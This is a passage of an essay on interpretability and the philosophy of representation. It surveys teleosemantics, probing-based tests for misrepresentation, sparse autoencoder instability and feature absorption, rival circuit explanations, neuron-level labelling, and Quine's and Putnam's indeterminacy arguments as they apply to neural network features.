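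Dretske later suggested that a state can represent the distant thing rather than the cue if the creature can keep learning new cues for it. Barry Loewer objected that learning ends at death, which leaves a fixed list of cues that the state might represent instead. For a network, the list is complete when training ends. The philosopher Karl Bergman proposes accepting that some representations are indeterminate, much as some words are vague. This seems reasonable for many features. There may be no fact about whether a feature means "horse" or "horse-shaped", in which case either label would be more precise than the feature.

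Next-word prediction raises a different problem. The loss compares the model's predicted words with the actual ones and contains no term for any feature. This isn't a serious objection by itself, because the loss still affects features indirectly, as the formula above shows, and natural selection doesn't reward hearts separately from animals either. It is harder to show that the resulting function has anything to do with horses. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) argues that teleosemantics needs functions directed at things in the world, and that these are difficult to find in a task of predicting missing words. If a training text contains the false claim that the earth is flat, a feature that helps the model predict "flat" has done what training rewarded.

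Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière suggest that later stages of training can supply the missing connection, because they push the model towards answers that fit the facts. A feature might then have one function from predicting text and another from this later training, and the theory leaves open which one determines its meaning.

### Errors as bad predictions

A commenter on *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* rejects the appeal to functions and proposes that when a neuron fires in response to a cow at night, this is a mistake only if it leads to bad predictions. An observer who confidently expects a torch to reveal a horse is wrong if it reveals a cow. But if the observer gives even odds to brown fur and to black and white patches, "horse or cow at night" may accurately describe what the neuron means. The commenter adds that we can mistake a comet for a star even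 though the difference has no particular importance for our evolution.

We can run a similar test by giving a dark picture of a cow to a model that cleans up noisy pictures. If the model draws a mane whenever the feature fires, its later layers are treating the animal as a horse. This test needs no training history, so it works even on a network that came about by chance. But a wrong output doesn't show which part of the network caused it. The feature might mean "horse or cow at night" while the later layers respond as if it meant only "horse". Some errors also leave the output correct, for instance when horses and cows need the same answer.

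*Readout Representation* (2025) also sets aside what caused a state, and defines what the state represents by the information that can be read out of it. This is meant to allow for illusions and dreams. Under this definition, the activations caused by a cow seen at night represent a horse if they decode as "horse". But the result depends on the choice of decoder, and a decoder the researcher trained may extract information that the network's own later layers never use.

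### Harding's three conditions

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns these ideas into experiments on language models. Activations represent a property if they carry information about it, the network uses that information for its task, and the activations can misrepresent the property. In one imagined example, BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects it has treated "waltzes" as a verb.

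To test for information, the researcher trains a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the part of speech $Z$ from the activations $h$, and tries it on new sentences. The probe's average loss $L$ sets a minimum on the information shared by $Z$ and $h$:

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h) \geq H(Z) - L$$

If a word is equally likely to be a noun or a verb, $H(Z)$ is 1 bit, and a loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about which it is.

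A researcher can test whether the model uses the information a probe detects by editing the activations to make the probe less certain, then checking whether the output gets worse in the expected way. For example, a model might give "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1% after "the man with the children". If removing information about singular and plural changes this to 50% each, the model was probably using it. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, the edit has damaged something else.

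The researcher tests for misrepresentation by moving the activations towards the correct answer, which here is that "waltzes" is a noun. If BERT then gives the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical, the original activations misrepresented the word.

Both edits should leave other information alone, so Harding also requires that the predictions of probes for other properties stay nearly the same. One way to do this is to adjust the activations step by step, starting from $h_0$, to reduce

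$$L_{\text{CE}}\big(p_Z,\, g_Z(h)\big) + \sum_{Y \neq Z} \lambda_Y\, L_{\text{CE}}\big(g_Y(h_0),\, g_Y(h)\big).$$

Here $p_Z$ is the correct answer, $g_Z$ and $g_Y$ are probes, $L_{\text{CE}}$ measures how far a prediction is from its target, and $\lambda_Y$ sets how strongly to protect property $Y$. Copying activations from another sentence would not be enough, because we would first have to know that those activations were correct. Nobody can test every property or every probe, so the evidence is always a matter of degree. When two properties are so closely linked that no edit separates them, Harding allows that it may be indeterminate which one the activations represent.

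The same method could be applied to the night cow. If moving the activations from "horse" to "cow" improved the output, that would be evidence of an error, but the same change would also help a model that had correctly narrowed the animal down to "horse or cow" and was uncertain which. A researcher should therefore check whether the original output was confidently wrong. The result also depends on the list of possible answers the method starts from. If the only options were "horse or cow at night" and "anything else", the original activations would need no correction.

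Later work disagrees about whether the possibility of error should be a condition for representation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops it, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. It also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which makes explanations less general. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) sets standards for beliefs (accuracy, use, coherence and uniformity) and considers a separate condition about misrepresentation redundant for that purpose.

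Geiger and colleagues keep the condition and consider an algorithm that matches a network almost perfectly. We could treat the exceptions as cases where the network misrepresents the algorithm's variables. But a more complicated algorithm that included the exceptions would match the network perfectly, leaving no errors, so we also need a reason to prefer the simpler one.

### Whose standard of correctness?

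Harding's test for misrepresentation requires a correct answer from outside the network, which experts can supply. A linguist can say that "waltzes" is a noun, and a vet with a torch can say that the animal is a cow. The vet's judgment establishes that the animal isn't a horse, but not that the feature means "horse".

Yiling Wu's *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) sets a stricter standard, requiring that a failure count as one within the system's own organisation, not just in an observer's judgment. During training, the loss makes errors count in something like this way. Once the weights are fixed, perhaps nothing in the network registers a mistake unless a later layer corrects it.

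*The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) examines a small network whose four first-layer neurons detect whether each of two numbers is positive or negative. The researchers built it by hand and know exactly what it computes, yet they write that "any assignment of semantics is necessarily ours". That claim may be too strong for networks trained on expert judgments. If radiologists' grades determined the loss, and a feature's firing on a hospital's stamp made the network's answers worse, the firing was an error by both the radiologists' standard and the one used to train the network.

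The experts' standard for what counts as an error can more easily differ from the one set by training when the experts had no part in the training. A biologist would say that a feature labelled "zinc-binding site" is wrong when it fires on a site that binds only cobalt. But ESM-2 learned by predicting hidden amino acids. If both kinds of site require the same amino acids, firing on both would have helped the model predict them, and the mistake would be in the label.

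## Whether the evidence picks out one set of features and meanings

Correcting the label "zinc-binding site" makes sense only if there is a definite feature to relabel. SAE features depend on the training run, and another run on the same activations might have produced different ones. We would then have two sets of labels for one network, and each might accurately describe its own set of features.

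### One network, two dictionaries

SAE training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs that differed only in their seeds. Only 30% of the features recurred across seeds for an SAE with about 131,000 features, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B. Features also varied with the seed in other layers, in two other language models and with several SAE designs. They varied more in TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the most active entries, than in SAEs with the kind of sparsity penalty described earlier.

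No two runs produce exactly the same directions, so these figures depend on what counts as the same feature. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) follows Paulo and Belrose's method and sets out the calculation. It compares each decoder direction $\mathbf{a}_i$ from one run with each direction $\mathbf{b}_j$ from the other,

$$S_{ij} = |\cos(\mathbf{a}_i, \mathbf{b}_j)|,$$

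and then pairs the features one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible. On the strictest of its measures, a feature counts as shared only if its encoder and decoder directions both lead to the same partner, with a similarity above 0.7 each time. A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 45 degrees, so this is hardly a demanding idea of sameness, although two random directions in a space this large would almost never come that close.

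The features that recur across training runs seem to be the more important ones. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), frequent features with a clear meaning tend to be stable, while rare or context-specific ones vary a lot. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues estimated the probability that each feature would reappear in a new run in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). The stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the next word. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to uncommon strings of text.

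Gerasimov and colleagues think the unstable features are more than noise. Using artificial data whose true features they knew, they found that SAEs could recover the right subspace but learn different directions within it. For example, researchers have found that language models represent the days of the week as a ring of points in a plane. Every training run might find that plane, but one dictionary could cover it with directions that point at Monday, Wednesday and Saturday, and another with directions that point between days. A labeller would label the two dictionaries differently, and only a label for the whole plane, such as "day of the week", would fit both.

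Similar directions don't guarantee similar effects either. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore recommends also checking whether removing each of two matched features changes the output in the same way. In the image model DINOv2, the share of pairs that passed rose from layer 6 to layer 11. The paper leaves open whether a feature that passes would keep its name in the other dictionary. Testing this would require denser annotations of object parts and textures.

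### Splitting and absorption

The features an SAE learns also depend on the size of its dictionary. A small SAE may have one feature for mathematics where a larger one has separate features for algebra and geometry, which researchers call feature splitting. The larger dictionary isn't necessarily closer to the truth. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes with six directions, one for each. A larger SAE could instead learn nine features, one for each combination, such as "red square" and "blue circle", and would then need only one active feature for each picture instead of two. With as many features as training examples, an SAE could memorise every example, and we would learn nothing general about the network from its features.

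Feature absorption causes a different problem for labels. In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a feature that fires on words starting with S but not on "short" or "small", because features for those words fire instead. They report that in 2024 David Chanin and colleagues found absorption in hundreds of SAEs.

The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose that the network's activations for any word starting with S contain 3 units of a direction $\mathbf{u}$. For "short", they also contain 4 units of a perpendicular direction $\mathbf{v}$, which carries everything else about the word. An SAE with two entries can represent $3\mathbf{u} + 4\mathbf{v}$ exactly in either of these ways:

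| Dictionary | "Starts with S" entry | "Short" entry | Total activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| separate entries, $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| absorbing entry, $\mathbf{u}$ and $(3\mathbf{u}+4\mathbf{v})/5$ | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The reconstruction is perfect in both cases, so training prefers the dictionary with less activity. Jin and colleagues prove a general version. If the "short" entry takes over a share $\alpha$ of the first-letter signal $z_1$, and $z_2$ is the rest, the total is

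$$(1-\alpha)\,z_1 + \sqrt{(\alpha z_1)^2 + z_2^2}.$$

In the example, this falls from 7 with no absorption to about 5.8 at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 5 at $\alpha = 1$. Training a TopK SAE similarly favors absorption, because absorption uses one of the permitted active entries instead of two.

In a test on new words, the label "starts with S" would be wrong about "short", so "starts with S, except 'short'" would score better. But the network represents the first letter of "short" just as it does for other words, and the exception comes entirely from the SAE. The simpler label therefore correctly describes the network's direction $\mathbf{u}$ but not the SAE's entry. Removing the entry to test whether the network uses first letters would also show no effect on "short".

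Jin and colleagues try to prevent absorption by adding a penalty that looks at many words together. For each feature $i$ and the feature $j$ whose decoder direction is most similar, they list the activations of each over a batch and compute

$$\rho_{ij}^2\left(\|\mathbf{z}_i\|_2 + \|\mathbf{z}_j\|_2\right),$$

where $\|\mathbf{z}_i\|_2$ is the length of feature $i$'s list, treated as a vector, and $\rho_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of the two directions, or zero if that is negative.

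In a batch with "short" once and 99 other words that start with S, separate entries have lengths $\sqrt{100 \times 9} = 30$ and 4, for a total of 34. With absorption, the lengths are $\sqrt{99 \times 9} \approx 29.85$ and 5, for a total of 34.85. The ordinary sparsity penalty is lower with absorption (302 against 304), but this sum is lower with separate entries. The weight $\rho^2$ widens the gap, because it is zero for the perpendicular directions and 0.36 for the overlapping ones.

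Jin and colleagues tested the penalty on SAEs with 65,536 features for Gemma 2 2B. It reduced splitting and absorption without worsening reconstruction, and did better than OrtSAE, a design that only pushes similar directions apart. Matryoshka SAEs, which require smaller parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations by themselves, reduced both problems further but reconstructed less accurately. The theoretical guarantee depends on a condition that held for 88.1% of 4,555 absorption pairs. Jin and colleagues also warn that the penalty might suppress distinct features with similar directions. The penalty hardly changed the scores of automatic labels, which suggests that those scores don't reflect absorption very well.

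### Rival explanations of a small network

Better SAEs wouldn't help if the tests themselves allow several explanations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines how many they allow, using networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and had learned XOR perfectly.

They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that give the right answers by themselves, and found 85. They then tried to interpret the neurons in these circuits as logic gates, requiring each neuron's activations to match its gate's values exactly. This gave 25 different explanations.

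They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for the XOR of inputs A and B and looking for neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps. One algorithm checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether the inputs are not both 1, and answers 1 if both checks succeed. The other checks whether only A is 1 and whether only B is 1, and answers 1 if either check succeeds.

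| A, B | At least one | Not both | Only A | Only B | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The intermediate columns all differ, so these are different accounts of how the network reaches its answer. Méloux and colleagues found perfect matches for both algorithms, 159 in all, and every one passed the replacement test used in causal abstraction. Unlike the triviality result for causal abstraction, their result doesn't depend on allowing extremely complicated translations.

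A language model has to use the same neurons for many tasks, which might rule out some rival explanations, but it also has far more combinations of neurons to search. Nobody could check them all, so a researcher who finds one explanation that passes the tests doesn't know how many others would. Méloux and colleagues suggest that a researcher who wants only to predict or control the network may not need a unique explanation. Someone who wants to know what the network is computing would need stricter criteria, or several kinds of evidence that have to agree.

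### Neurons as the unit

In 2026, several groups argued for going back to labelling neurons. Everyone who downloads a model gets the same neurons, and using them doesn't require training a dictionary or leave part of the activations unexplained. Neurons are also less arbitrary than other directions, because the network applies its nonlinear function to each one separately. Arora and colleagues think earlier comparisons were unfair to neurons because they used the outputs of the MLP, whose axes aren't special in this way. Circuits built from the neurons' own activations were about a hundred times smaller than circuits built from those outputs. When they also used a better method for choosing neurons, about 200 neurons accounted almost perfectly for how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects.

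Cammarata goes further and argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. That evidence came from InceptionV1, the image classifier with the cat-and-car neuron. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer seemed interpretable. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements to its architecture, and judged 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. On this view, most neurons that still look polysemantic began with one job and extended it to related ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" went on to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. A labeller who saw only the examples that activate the finished neuron might reasonably judge them unrelated.

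Shone and Dunlap reach a similar conclusion from what neurons add to the output. Each neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream, and neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. A neuron can still fire in unrelated contexts, as the "John" neuron does. In the companion article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they found that neurons usually detected harmful text better than keyword search but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also found that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did.

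It is less clear how much of a network we would have to label. Tigges and colleagues silenced the weakest 92.2% of activations among the neurons in one model's experts (groups of neurons that the model switches on for particular tokens), and its loss rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on the rise in loss to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. A full account of one token therefore gets much longer as models grow, even if every label in it is good. This doesn't show that any particular neuron is hard to label.

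Tigges and colleagues also report that descriptions of neurons predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage. But the comparison was with random text, so a description as broad as "dogs" could score just as well for a neuron that fires on mentions of poodles.

If we choose neurons as the features, they don't depend on an SAE's seed, but they still depend on the network's own seed and size. Cammarata reports that a single neuron for many kinds of car in a small network is replaced by separate neurons for specific cars in larger ones. This is much like feature splitting, except that the network itself makes the division. A label on a neuron therefore has the advantage of referring to something stable within one network, but another network may divide up cars differently.

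The same direction may have different effects in different conditions. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector that makes a language model do four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each make the model do one task, but make it do an unrelated task when added together. Because Hewitt trained the vectors to behave this way, they are weak evidence about the features that networks learn by themselves, but they do show that a direction's label can need to specify a strength.

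### Computation without features to name

Even if everyone agreed on which features to label, features might not account for everything a network does. The "strong feature hypothesis" is some researchers' name for the view that a network's whole computation consists of directions, each with a meaning people can understand by itself. If that were true, a large enough catalogue of labels would describe the network completely.

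AlphaZero, which chooses chess moves partly by searching through possible continuations, may prefer one move because thousands of its continuations turned out better on average. Some variable must record the choice, but perhaps nothing inside the system represents the reason. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that in any mind, some knowledge must lie in how the system works and not in anything it represents. If a player could follow a rule only by looking up an internal statement of it, applying that statement would require another rule, and so on without end.

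Other variables may have a clear function but no recognisable subject. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, and a network might have a feature that counts in the same way. The inputs that activate it most strongly could be about anything, so a labeller would find no theme in them. We could understand the feature only by working out the calculation it is part of.

Good labels for the features that do exist can still be correct, and nobody has measured how much of a language model works in these other ways. But a model could pursue a goal without any feature that represents it, which makes it less likely that checking a list of all its features could show the model is safe. According to Lindsey, Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components, but has shifted its priorities substantially over the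 past year.

### Rabbits and rabbit parts

Even if researchers agreed on the features, an argument by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine suggests that the features' meanings could still be open. In his example, a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word might mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Pointing can't distinguish these meanings, because whenever one of the three things is present, the others are too. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same one as before, but would first have to translate "same", and Quine held that each of the three meanings would fit the speaker's answers under a suitable translation of that word.

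Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues use this argument in *Concept Alignment* (2024) to warn that an AI system may use our words without sharing our concepts. One of their examples is a classifier that learned to apply "wolf" to the snow behind the wolves. That problem is much easier than Quine's. A picture of a wolf on grass would expose the mistake, as "coffin" did for the coffee feature, but no hard negative can exist for "gavagai" because every picture of a rabbit also contains an undetached rabbit part.

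For most purposes, we can ignore the difference between the labels "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part". Both predict the same activations and the same effects of an edit, so using the wrong one wouldn't mislead anyone. The difference might matter if the network also counted things, since one rabbit has many parts. But we could then relabel the counting features to fit either label, just as Quine's linguist could retranslate "same".

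### Reassigning what words refer to

Putnam's permutation argument, from *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), allows much stranger meanings. It was aimed at the idea that words get their reference from which sentences are true. Imagine a world that contains only a horse called Bess, a cow called Daisy and a barn, with the cow in the barn. Now shift every reference along by one, from the horse to the cow, from the cow to the barn and from the barn to the horse:

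| Expression | Usual reference | Reassigned reference |
|---|---|---|
| "Bess" | the horse | the cow |
| "Daisy" | the cow | the barn |
| "the barn" | the barn | the horse |
| "is a horse" | the horse | the cow |
| "is an animal" | the horse, the cow | the cow, the barn |
| "is in" | the cow in relation to the barn | the barn in relation to the horse |

"Bess is a horse" is still true, because "Bess" now refers to the cow and "is a horse" now applies to the cow. "Daisy is in the barn" is still true and "Bess is in the barn" is still false. So is "the barn is an animal", because "the barn" now refers to the horse, which the reassigned "is an animal" leaves out. In general, if $\pi$ is the reassignment and $P$ is the set of things a predicate applies to,

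$$a \in P \iff \pi(a) \in \pi(P),$$

and the same holds for relations. Every sentence built from these words therefore keeps its truth value. Putnam showed how to do this for all possible worlds at once, so knowing what would be true in other circumstances doesn't help.

This is a problem for any theory on which a feature's content depends only on its relations to other features, because we could change all the contents together without changing those relations. The obvious reply is that horses cause the horse feature to fire and barns don't. Putnam answered that the reference of "cause" can be reassigned along with that of every other word. But his answer applies equally to everything anyone says, so a researcher who is content to use "horse" and "cause" to describe the world has no special reason to stop using them to describe a network.

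### Are some meanings more natural?

David Lewis replied in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) that a word refers to the most natural of the candidates that fit how people use it, so fitting the true sentences is not enough. A property is more natural when the things that share it really resemble each other. The reassigned "is an animal" applies to both a cow and a barn, which have very little in common, so on his view the phrase keeps its ordinary meaning. Lewis took naturalness to be a fact about the world, not another sentence that Putnam could reinterpret.

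For features, this would favour "horse" over "horse or cow at night" when both fit the evidence equally well. It would not override training that clearly rewarded the feature for firing on both horses and cows at night. We would also need a way to measure naturalness other than just asking people which label they prefer.

Simplicity is an obvious way to choose between dictionaries, but which one is simpler depends on what we count. If we count English words, "starts with S" is simpler than "starts with S, except 'short'". The dictionary with the exception is simpler if we count activity, as SAE training does, at 302 against 304. Sparsity therefore favored the less natural meaning in the one case where we knew the answer. Jin and colleagues' penalty reverses this result, but they designed it because they had already judged the exceptions to be distortions, so the choice depends partly on their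 own sense of which concepts are natural.

John Wentworth's research on natural abstractions offers a measure that doesn't mention people. Wentworth calls a variable $\Lambda$ a natural latent of several parts of a system if the parts are nearly independent once we know $\Lambda$, and if we can work out $\Lambda$ from any single part. For two parts, the first condition is

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) \approx P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda).$$

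Let $X_1$ be an animal's head and $X_2$ its legs, in a world with only horses and cows. Once we know the species, the head tells us little more about the legs, and either part is enough to identify the species. If we know only that the animal is "a horse or a cow at night", the head still tells us which legs to expect, so that description fails the test. The test seems to measure something close to what Lewis wanted, and it excludes the disjunction without relying on anyone's taste. But it doesn't exclude "undetached horse part". It also describes the world rather than the network, so whether a network's features follow such variables is a separate, empirical question.

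Comparing networks might show whether the evidence picks out one set of features and meanings. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Minyoung Huh and colleagues (2024) argue that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If many independent networks developed a feature for horses, and none developed one for both horses and cows seen at night, we would have some reason to think that "horse" reflects the world rather than one network's quirks.

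Critics of the hypothesis point out that the networks aren't very independent. People produced the photographs and text they learn from and decided what was worth recording, so agreement between networks may reflect how the world looks to us. Researchers are also more likely to notice features that recur and that they can name. The best examples of agreement, such as edge detectors, are close to the mathematically optimal way to encode a picture, so they are little evidence that networks will represent horses in the same way. The shared model could also contain shared mistakes, as Landau and Keren argued.

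The usual measurements compare geometry rather than features, for instance whether two networks both place horses nearer to cows than to barns. As Rane and colleagues note, a similar geometry doesn't guarantee that a network uses human concepts in a human way. Two networks could match perfectly on these distances and still divide the space into different features, just as SAEs trained with different seeds divide a single network's space differently.
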